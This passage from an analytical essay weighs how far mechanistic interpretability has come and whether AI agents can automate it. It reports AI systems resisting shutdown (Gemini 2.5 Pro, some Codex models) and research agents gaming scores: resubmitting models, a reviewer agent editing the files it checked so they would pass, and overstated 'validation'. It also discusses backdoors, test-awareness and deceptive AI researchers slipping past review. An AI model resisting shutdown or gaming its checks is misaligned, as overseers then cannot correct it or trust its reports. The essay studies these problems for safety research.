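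| Circuit tracing | Answers to questions about one output token | Satisfying for about a quarter of prompts in 2025, after hours of work |
| Jacobian lens | Detection and some answers | Misses most automatic processing |
| Translation into text | Answers in whole sentences | May invent details |
| Written reasoning | Detection and some answers | May not match the computation |

Look-up is the furthest from working, because it requires descriptions that hold for every input. Ameisen and colleagues looked for such descriptions in the fixed weights between features. They succeeded with the addition of small numbers, where features that favour an answer ending in 5 receive input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Outside such narrow subjects, they found most connections hard to understand. Some weights link features that are never active together, and the weights leave out effects that pass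 through attention heads. Researchers can find a feature with a plausible label almost anywhere in a frontier model, but they usually can't work out everything it does.

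## Are the remaining barriers small or large?

Researchers who know these results equally well disagree about what to expect next. Around the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI, the first author of the sparse-circuit study, defended that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

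Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible, and the Google DeepMind team can't rule out achieving it with enough time and investment. They disagree about how far away it is and how to measure progress. Gao wants explanations that pass increasingly strict tests of completeness, while the DeepMind team wants results on tasks that matter for safety.

### How much detail would a person need?

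A commenter on Gao's essay asked what ambitious interpretability was supposed to make possible, and suspected that the goal was either unattainable or not very ambitious. To answer arbitrary questions about an AI system, a person would have to keep an impossible amount of detail in mind, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail. Giving the person plenty of time and letting them consider only the details relevant to one question doesn't fully solve the problem, because to be certain of the answer, they would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the network makes it wrong. If the answer only has to be better supported than answers from simpler methods, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious.

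The amount of reading may be the smaller problem. If one page could explain a million weights, which is probably optimistic, a model with a trillion weights would need a million pages. A large team could read that much, as it could with a program of a million rules, and nobody would have to remember it all.

Hidden structure is harder to deal with, but how much it matters depends on the question. A model might have a clear circuit for reporting bank balances, plus five neurons that change the figure when one customer's name appears. An analyst can explain why the model gave the right balance yesterday by tracing that one computation and seeing that the five neurons were inactive. But checking whether the model always gives the right balance requires finding those neurons, which could be anywhere. The commenter's objection is therefore much stronger for questions about everything a model might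 do than about one thing it did. The complexity theorems show a similar gap between explaining one input and explaining all of them.

Some sceptics go further and think that explanations of better systems must become too complicated to use. Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He argues that they should therefore be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists aren't discouraged from studying. His point about design is weak, since people design a network's architecture and training but not the procedures it learns.

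Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives a better version of the comparison, in which biologists work with imperfect measurements, whereas AI researchers can read every number in a network and repeat any experiment with one thing changed. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this optimism. According to Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the company provides interpretability tools to businesses and has raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

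Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, also likes the comparison with biology but draws a more modest conclusion from it. He told Robert Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that biology is a very fruitful subject even though it lacks the elegant laws of physics, and that networks may likewise be too complex to ever understand fully. Doctors cure many diseases without fully understanding a single cell. So the comparison gives more reason to expect useful partial understanding than to expect that we could look up every part of a network.

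### Could an explanation miss something important?

A 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, described mechanistic work as a way to determine whether statements about a network are true. One of its examples is an image model that detects dogs' heads. The layer before the detector contains separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a linear probe can combine these to predict a dog's head very accurately. A researcher who relied on the probe would place the dog-head detector one layer too early, a mistake that tracing the network's connections would correct.

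This advantage helps most with claims that something is present. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), Nanda described one traditional aim as reverse-engineering a model so fully that researchers could be sure it contained no deception. He once believed interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks that, without a breakthrough, neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will provide them for systems much smarter than people. One reason is that it's hard to prove a model contains no deception. Even if researchers understood 99 percent of the model, the deception might be in the remaining 1 percent.

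How worrying this is depends on what the unexplained part contains. The team at Google DeepMind suspects that networks have some readable structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also improve performance. Nearly all the field's successes concern the readable structure. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to it, but he isn't sure. If he is right, researchers could ignore much of the long tail and still find these abilities.

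Gao wants to make the missing part measurable. One of his tests starts with a written explanation of when a feature activates, such as "on opening quotation marks". Researchers use the explanation alone to predict the feature's activations, then replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones. If the explanation is complete, the model should work as well as before.

Another test, causal scrubbing, checks whether each part of a circuit carries only the information attributed to it. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's quotation circuit supposedly records only whether the opening quotation mark is single or double. Researchers could replace its activation with its activation on an unrelated text that has the same kind of opening mark. If the model's prediction changes, the neuron also carried other information. This test is stricter than freezing the nodes outside a circuit at their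 average activations, as OpenAI's researchers did.

Gao concedes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can devise, so the field has to use weaker metrics and make them stricter over time. He also sees a problem with incentives, because nobody wants to publish a result that is more rigorous than an earlier one but looks no more impressive.

Researchers may have fairly good explanations of a model's parts even when their explanation of the whole scores zero. In a hypothetical example, replacing one layer with its explanation preserves 90 percent of the model's performance, and each further replacement preserves 90 percent of what is left. After 48 layers, less than 1 percent remains. But researchers can't use a metric that stays at zero to tell whether they are getting closer, so Gao's claim that progress is easy to measure holds only for the weaker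 metrics.

Even a very high score could hide a rare problem, because a behaviour that affects one token in a million barely changes the average loss. Random tests of a program can miss rare problems in the same way.

Nanda proposes combining several imperfect safeguards. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Three safeguards that each miss one case in ten would reach that figure if their failures were independent, since $0.1^3=0.001$. But a very intelligent, deceptive system would search for a plan that all three miss, so their failures would not be independent. Nanda therefore values the combination but doesn't expect it to make superintelligent systems safe. He made this argument after Amodei published his appeal for better interpretability, and he still thinks interpretability research is worth funding.

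### When a network compensates for missing parts

Researchers often remove part of a network to find out what it does. This can mislead them because other parts sometimes take over its role, an effect called self-repair. Suppose an attention head adds 3 points to the score of the correct answer. When researchers remove it, a later head that normally adds nothing contributes 2 points. The score falls by only 1, so the first head looks a third as important as it is.

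Negative heads, which lower the score of an answer that other heads promote, cause a related problem. If one head adds 3 points to the score and a negative head responds by subtracting 1, removing the first head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 points instead of 3.

Researchers can correct both measurements by holding the later head at its usual value while they remove the first, and they then see the full 3 points. However, they have to know which later head to hold. A model with 1,000 heads has about 500,000 pairs, which a computer could test, but about 166 million groups of three. The unlimited experiments that Goodfire emphasises help much less when many parts compensate for one another than when only a few do.

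The commenter who questioned the aims of ambitious work used to be more optimistic that imperfect arguments about a network's internals could still be far more dependable than simpler methods. The commenter became less optimistic because self-repair and negative heads cause problems in practice as well as in theory. The Google DeepMind team also cites self-repair as one reason it thinks near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach.

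OpenAI's sparse models offer some hope. Disabling a circuit in these models severely reduced performance on its task, so nothing else in the model could adequately replace it. However, this was tested on only three simple circuits.

A successful intervention can also mislead. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of a study that altered a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave directions to the tower by train to Rome, as if the researchers had replaced one fact with another. Later work found that the altered model also answered "Rome" when a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born. The alteration had apparently drowned out the old fact without removing it. This matters for safety because someone trying to make a model forget how to make a weapon may only be suppressing the knowledge, and suppression is easier to undo than removal.

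Experiences like this have made the Google DeepMind team doubt that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. The team now thinks that both kinds of evidence can mislead, and that rigour comes mostly from trying to disprove one's own explanation.

### Will findings carry over to new models?

Gao expects human-level AI to look very different from today's models, which he sees as a reason to seek deep understanding. He compares shallow methods to fixing a program by changing settings until it works. The fix may last, but someone who doesn't know why it worked can't tell when it will fail. The Google DeepMind team thinks that if powerful AI arrives soon, the first truly dangerous systems will resemble current language models. It therefore prefers to study the newest models and is wary of very small ones, because their quirks may not appear in other models.

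Both strategies depend on findings carrying over from one model to another, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. The Google DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. But another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after this clarification, so confusion about priorities evidently didn't fully explain their behaviour.

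Simple methods may also stop working as models become more capable. One such method forces a model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is" and then lets it continue. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post suspected that this works partly because current models don't guard against it. The commenter proposed teaching a model about the trick now to see whether it learns to resist.

General ideas about networks seem to last longer than particular methods. Superposition, for example, has remained relevant for years and across different model designs. Goodfire reports that its researchers recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences. This result fits the natural abstraction hypothesis.

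The behaviour researchers want to explain has also become more complex, so interpretability could improve every year and still fall further behind. Early circuit studies explained how a model chose one word. The Google DeepMind team now wants to understand models that reason at length, use tools and act over many turns, and it finds that most existing techniques work poorly on them. Each token a model writes is partly random and affects everything after it, so an explanation of one step may reveal little about why the model reached its final result.

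### Has progress been fast or slow?

Gao supports his optimism by comparing OpenAI's sparse circuits with a circuit published in 2022, which completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. The 2022 circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left the neuron layers unexplained. The sparse circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and they pass a slightly stricter test of faithfulness.

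The comparison overstates the newer work's progress, because OpenAI trained the models behind the sparse circuits to be readable, whereas the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that researchers could extend the technique to existing models. The factored version of GPT-2 Small described earlier gave his guess some support in 2026, though researchers tested its circuits on only four tasks.

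A simple circuit also reveals little about the rest of the model. Gao admits that neurons chosen at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is about uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, so small size alone evidently doesn't make a network understood.

People who are less impressed mostly judge the research by what it has achieved outside its own metrics. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a late 2023 discussion, one participant thought the field was far from ambitious success because its explanations accounted for little of what models could do, but found the early results on sparse autoencoders encouraging. Sparse autoencoders then became the field's largest effort. Nanda says he learned little from the first half of 2024, when his team worked on reconstructing activations more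 accurately, and more once the team started asking what the autoencoders were useful for.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has been sceptical for longer. In what appears to be his reply to the Google DeepMind post, he recalls leaving interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 list of research priorities, because he had doubts about it. In a 2025 essay, he calls the mechanistic programme a misguided quest. He thinks the disappointing outcome was entirely foreseeable and blames it partly on excessive reverence for Chris Olah, one of the field's founders. He deserves some credit for his early scepticism, since many others expected more. But slow progress with one set of methods doesn't show that better methods can't be found.

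Potts is much more positive, and points out that researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end. That is a good reason not to dismiss a young field, but a list of ideas that eventually succeeded leaves out the ones that never did. He also credits interpretability with improvements to models, such as better ways for language models to keep track of word order, though this depends on counting informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability.

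Potts uses a narrower definition of interpretability when he discusses safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis and changed the training. Potts doesn't count this as a success for interpretability because, as far as the public knows, no circuit or other mechanistic finding played a part. He concludes that interpretability has not really come close to making AI safer. The case might count as a success under his broader definition, but under either one it gives little support to the idea that people need to reverse-engineer a network to fix it.

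Optimists can reply that few people have tried. In 2025 Goodfire guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full-time, and Nanda estimated a couple of hundred. With so few researchers, a few disappointing years are weak evidence about what is possible, though they are stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders, which received a large share of the effort.

People also disagree about whether usefulness is a fair test at this stage. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that demanding a plan for impact steers people away from important science. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, practical steps. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

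### Which disagreements would remain under one standard?

Much of the dispute is about how much understanding is enough. Anthropic's researchers tried a simpler method of making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested before they used the Jacobian lens. They measured how the model's activations differed between a prompt that described its situation as a test and one that described it as a conversation with a real user. When they subtracted this difference from its activations, its rate of misbehaviour in tests rose from zero to about 8 percent. Nanda stresses that years of work towards near-complete understanding contributed essentially nothing to this result, which needed only one pair of prompts.

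But the 8 percent has more than one possible explanation. The subtracted direction might contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused part of the result. The Google DeepMind team raises this possibility but doubts that it happened here. The simple method was enough to show that the tests were unreliable, but not to establish exactly how the model would behave outside them. Deeper understanding would help to settle such doubts. Gao compares today's experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can give a confusing picture, whereas a proper debugger quickly exposes wrong assumptions.

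The barriers look fairly small if the aim is to get warnings that people can then investigate. They look large if the aim is a correct account of every part of a frontier model, because Gao's strictest metrics are at zero and the Google DeepMind team finds that larger autoencoders keep picking up concepts that smaller ones left in the error. The error therefore contains real information, not just noise, and the team sees no sign that it will disappear.

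People who share a standard can still disagree about how much time to allow for meeting it. A commenter on Gao's essay who defended ambitious work expected to mostly agree with its critics about how good current projects are. They call a project promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. The Google DeepMind team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years, but particularly values results within two to five, in case powerful AI arrives that soon.

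The main factual disagreement is about whether small successes will accumulate. Gao thinks better metrics could lead to an interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and that studying it would teach researchers a lot about making an interpretable GPT-2. Researchers could look for patterns that recur inside networks and use them to make their methods more efficient. If he is right, each model should take less effort for its size than the one before. But if larger models mostly add new and messier rules of thumb, the effort will grow at least as fast as the models do.

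## Does interpretability research have to be fully automated?

If the effort of explaining a model grows as fast as the model does, a few hundred human researchers will need a lot of help from AI. AI companies say they already get such help with their research in general. According to Mint, Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means level AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, one step short of full automation. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities.

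Both companies measured themselves, Anthropic by using Slack messages and other internal records. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-made work is risky. The figures also cover AI research as a whole, so they are weak evidence about interpretability, where AI is much better at some steps than at others. Those steps include choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, running experiments, judging whether the explanation holds and occasionally devising a new concept, such as superposition.

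### Forming and testing a hypothesis

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that run code and act on the results over many steps. (This is a different team from the one behind OneLife.) The agents had to explain 84 small networks trained to carry out known programs, so their explanations could be compared with the right ones. One network reads a row of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" it gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An early layer of neurons marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks.

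The team's system, HyVE, explains one component at a time:

1. It writes and runs code to observe the component, and might find that the early layer's activity differs between "x" and other letters.
2. It proposes a hypothesis, such as "this layer detects x".
3. It tests the hypothesis by intervening. If it gives the layer the activations from an "x" at a position with another letter, the output should change as if that letter were an "x".
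4. If the test fails, it proposes another hypothesis, up to a limit of three rounds.

In a sample of 17 components, the three strongest models nearly always formed hypotheses that followed from what they had observed. They had more trouble testing these hypotheses. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52 percent of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran code successfully 93 percent of the time, but its plans were weaker and more often left part of the hypothesis untested. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at working out what a whole circuit did, with 83 percent correct.

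Khan and colleagues then tested the agents on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude explained eight components correctly, GPT-5.4 six and Gemini only one. Gemini often treated activity that only correlated with the answer as a cause of it. Ten components is a small sample, but it's worrying that Gemini did so badly on a real network after giving the best circuit descriptions on artificial ones.

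Failed code is probably the easiest of these weaknesses to fix, because AI systems have rapidly improved at rerunning other people's experiments. Anthropic reports that in 2024 they could reproduce published results from a paper's code and data about 20 percent of the time, and that fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark for this. However, people had already chosen the behaviour and located the circuit before HyVE started.

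### Knowing which questions to pursue

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading conference.

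The agents did nearly all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. Of the researchers' eleven collaborators who answered a question about this before the runs, nine had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

One rejected paper illustrates how interpretability research can go wrong. An agent was asked to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. It tried six statistics computed from the model's internal activity, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that the internals offered no advantage. The reviewer called this conclusion a huge leap. Human researchers also have to judge, whenever a method fails, whether the idea is wrong or the attempt was too weak.

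The agents' initial ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents gave up on the ambitious ones after small tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A separate AI reviewer, which each agent could consult, never accepted a draft. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of rethinking the research.

The study covered two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better, as their judgement seems to have improved somewhat. According to Anthropic figures reported by gentic.news, when models were asked for the next step in a research session, the best model beat the human choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But a model can choose a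 sensible next step in a project that should have been abandoned days earlier, which is closer to what went wrong in the two rejected papers.

### Automating what a machine can check

The best argument for expecting rapid automation is that AI systems improve quickly at tasks that a machine can score. Interpretability might become such a task even if people never agree on what makes an explanation good.

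Suppose an AI researcher invents an interpretability method $I$. The method studies a model once and stores what it finds. A second agent then answers questions about the model, with and without those findings. The questions should be expensive to answer from the model's behaviour alone. For example, which of 10,000 extra training examples would improve the model most? Somebody can work out the answer once, by brute force, and use it to score every method that anyone proposes. A simple scoring rule is

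$$R(I)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[(a_t^{I}-a_t^{0})+\lambda\,(c_t^{0}-c_t^{I})\Big],$$

where $a_t^{I}$ and $a_t^{0}$ are the second agent's accuracy on questions of type $t$ with and without the findings, $c_t^{I}$ and $c_t^{0}$ are the computation it uses, and $\lambda$ sets how much a saving in computation is worth. The inventor never sees the types of question used for scoring. A linear probe trained for one purpose would therefore earn little, and a method that had captured something general about the model would earn more.

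If automating interpretability research works, it will work first on well-specified problems. Brute force can't settle whether a model is pursuing a hidden long-term goal. Another AI could judge the answers, but a system trained hard enough against a judge learns to exploit the judge's biases. Researchers can also hide a backdoor, a trigger that causes bad behaviour, in a model and score methods by whether they find it. But nobody knows how closely planted problems resemble those that arise on their own.

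A high score also wouldn't guarantee that people understood anything. The winning method might be a collection of small, unreadable networks, each good at one type of question. People could ask it questions but couldn't look up the answers themselves, so they would depend on the automated system for every answer.

The closest experiment automated research on training models to behave better, not on interpreting them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, saw its score and tried again.

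The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, and they combined these shares by taking a geometric mean. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is a third but the geometric mean is

$$(0.5\times0.5\times0)^{1/3}=0.$$

An agent therefore couldn't succeed by neglecting one of the benchmarks. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark the agents had never seen.

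For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

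Once people have chosen a problem and built a good score for it, current agents may not need much further direction, but building the score was a large part of the human contribution. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't carry over to other tests. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

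### High scores without understanding

Interpretability has much weaker scores than these. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent that was free to use any method, on 31 circuits. Both identified the circuit's task 77 percent of the time. But Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the network's activity, and in four it guessed from examples of inputs and outputs without loading the network. An AI trained to maximise this score could learn to skip interpretability altogether.

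Another way to score agents is to compare their explanations with those of human experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) did this with six published circuit analyses and an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent looked competitive with the experts, but so did a simpler system that received one fixed batch of results and couldn't run its own experiments.

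Claude had also memorized one of the answers, the circuit that completes a sentence with the right name. When asked directly, it recited the circuit, including the positions of individual attention heads. To test whether it relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Performance dropped substantially only when more than 70 percent of the mixture was scrambled. Memory may therefore explain some of the agent's success, but it can't explain all of it, since heavy scrambling did hurt performance.

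The experts' answers weren't always right either. They described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention only 42 percent of the time. Training an agent to agree with experts would teach it to repeat such mistakes.

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no answer key. If two attention heads really do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. Let $a$ be a head's average distance from the others in its group, measured by the effect of such swaps, and $b$ its average distance from the nearest other group. The score averages

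$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

over the heads. For the name-completing circuit in GPT-2 Small, the experts' groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. This is a real improvement because the score comes from the model itself. But it depends only on how a system groups the heads. A system could group them perfectly and describe every group wrongly.

A test of practical usefulness would avoid some of these problems, but agents can often pass such a test without looking inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) have not given interpretability agents a clear advantage.

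### Reviewing becomes the bottleneck

Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, calls mechanistic interpretability a "dream problem" for AI researchers, because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and interventions can test many of the claims. In his November 2025 talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan argued that the bottleneck had become reviewing and trusting the results rather than running the experiments.

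He offered this as his impression of the field, without measurements, but software developers seem to have had a similar experience. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic. If review takes a fraction $r$ of a project's time and AI makes everything else $s$ times faster, the whole project becomes

$$\frac{1}{r+(1-r)/s}$$

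times faster. With $r=0.2$ and $s=10$, that is about 3.6. Even instant experiments could not raise it above 5 unless review also became faster.

Tan and his colleagues therefore built an AI reviewer, MechEvalAgent, described in *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026). It assesses studies using yes-or-no checklists. For coherence, it compares a study's claims with its plan, code and results. For reproducibility, it runs the code, and a separate agent repeats the experiments without seeing the original report. For generalisability, it tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model.

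The team tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents had produced twenty, half of them replications of published work and half attempts at open questions, and people had written the other ten. Over 90 percent of the 30 failed at least one reproducibility check. In one replication, the agent reported that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, although the circuit had kept −4.2 percent of the model's performance, which means the circuit alone scored the wrong answer slightly higher than the right one. Tan described another agent whose "validation" of a circuit only checked whether each component was on the agent's own list.

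Three of the researchers reviewed the same work with the same checklists, with one person reviewing each study, and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. It usually took half an hour on AI-written work and about an hour on human work, compared with an average of 2.2 hours for a person. When it could read only the report, or couldn't run the code, its agreement with the human reviewers fell from over 80 percent to about 45 percent.

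The 51 extra problems are impressive, but the comparison somewhat favoured the AI reviewer, because it went over each study three times and a check counted as failed if any run failed it. Both sides also missed problems. If they had missed them independently, the overlap would suggest a total of about $87\times118/67\approx153$, or 15 more than the 138 they found between them. The true number could well be higher, since problems that are hard for a person to see may also be hard for an AI to see. During development, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so they would pass. The team mostly stopped this with stricter instructions and restricted access, but Tan says he doesn't know how to evaluate an AI evaluator.

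### When can people check without redoing the work?

People can sometimes check an explanation without knowing how its author found it, just as they can with a program. The account of OpenAI's bracket circuit correctly predicted surprising errors. An AI-written explanation that does the same deserves similar credit, as long as people choose some of the tests themselves.

People can also check a random sample. If at least 1 percent of a large set of explanations were wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes among 300 would be at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent. At 2.2 hours each, those checks would take one person about four months, which is feasible. But this assumes that the reviewer recognises every mistake, and the human reviewers in Bai and colleagues' study found only 63 percent of the problems that either they or MechEvalAgent reported. Sampling is also unlikely to catch a single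 false explanation of a dangerous mechanism, which is what a deceptive AI doing the research would try to get past reviewers.

Neither approach helps much if an AI reports that a model has no hidden goals, because a person can repeat the AI's experiments but can't easily tell which others it should have run.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI agents doing research could mislead people about whether a system is safe, even if the agents are honest. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. If copies of one model write a thousand studies, the studies may all share a flaw, so their agreement is much weaker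 evidence than agreement among independent researchers.

Interpretability seems safer in this respect than some other alignment research, because people can repeat an experiment on a model as often as they like without deploying it. Bowkis and colleagues' argument applies more strongly to the last step, concluding from a set of correct findings that a model is safe. They expect people to keep making that judgement early in automation and gradually hand it over to agents, which would then also be inventing the concepts and measures behind it.

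Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wants experts in other subjects to do more of the checking. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (January 2026) sets out eight research questions for building a system that these experts could use without understanding neural networks. A doctor, for example, could ask why a model had suggested a diagnosis, and an AI agent would trace the answer and explain it in medical terms. If the doctor spotted a false assumption, the agent would find the responsible parts of the model, change them permanently and test for side effects. Barez would judge explanations by whether they help experts catch errors rather than by whether experts find them convincing.

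This is a better standard than human approval, and researchers could measure it by planting errors and counting how many the experts catch. However, a doctor can only judge whether an explanation makes medical sense. The agent has to establish through its interventions whether the explanation describes what the model did. Experts can also be wrong. In one of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and breathlessness after a long flight, and the correction moves the model from a lung infection towards jet lag. Breathlessness after a flight can also be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, so making that correction permanent might be dangerous. The proposal is still a plan, and its hardest parts are untested.

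People at AI companies already see very little of what their agents do. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them (one in 2,000) to people. This monitoring is meant to detect misbehaviour by agents, not scientific mistakes, but an interpretability programme at the same scale would need a similar way to choose what people read.

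### How much automation does each step need?

The evidence that AI can automate interpretability research is weakest for coming up with new concepts. Chen and colleagues found that their agents tended to settle on a method already common in the literature. Of the agents' proposals on models' tendency to agree with users, 98 percent used the same basic approach. When the team accepted only proposals that an AI judge rated as novel, the winning methods became more unusual. In behavioural audits, one of them did much better than the ordinary method and the other did worse. None of the methods was a new idea on the scale of superposition. A fairer test would be to train a model only on text written before researchers described superposition, give it their experimental results, and see whether it arrives at the idea.

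For the three positions described at the start, the evidence points to different answers at different steps:

| Step | Position the evidence favours | Main thing nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | People, with AI assistance | Whether agents can pick interpretability problems worth months of work |
| Forming a hypothesis | Partial automation | Whether agents' hypotheses hold up for large circuits that nobody has located for them |
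| Running experiments | Partial automation, with little human help | Whether agents reliably run the right causal tests on a frontier model |
| Judging an explanation | Partial automation | Whether AI reviewers catch errors by stronger or deceptive AI researchers |
| Devising new concepts | People so far, but the evidence is thin | Whether AI can invent a concept that changes the field |

The middle steps need partial automation if the goal is look-up. For detection, a small team can still do a lot with probes and ordinary AI assistance.

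Nothing so far shows that interpretability research has to be fully automated. It would have to be only if AI could find the missing concepts and human researchers couldn't, and the experiments haven't tested either condition. If both held, people would have to let AI choose the questions and invent the concepts. Agents have done these parts of the work worst or hardly attempted them, and people would find the results hardest to check.

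## Can interpretability mature in time?

Interpretability can help with the first very powerful AI systems only if it is ready when they arrive. Dario Amodei's estimates in April 2025 implied that it could be several years late. By September 2026, he wanted the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up.

### Amodei's dates

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates were right, very powerful AI would be in use for three to nine years before anyone could use interpretability to reliably diagnose its problems.

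Amodei's standard for success is a check-up, like a brain scan, that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get round a model's safeguards. This is detection, though of many problems at once, and it requires much less than look-up.

Amodei's optimism came mostly from recent progress. Researchers could now trace a language model's steps and identify millions of concepts inside it, which they could not do a year earlier. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 percent. He also described an exercise in which one team planted a problem in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability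 tools.

One good year is weak evidence for a forecast about the next five to ten years. Some of the progress also looks less impressive now, because Google DeepMind's team found that sparse autoencoders, which produced those 30 million features, were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent.

Other people have repeated the estimate without adding evidence for it. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* attributes the 5 to 10 years to "AI companies" but cites only Amodei. It compares that estimate with forecasts of human-level AI by 2027, and warns that governments may have to choose between deploying powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind. That would be a real dilemma if the dates held, but the memo doesn't estimate them independently.

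### What happened to the 2027 goal?

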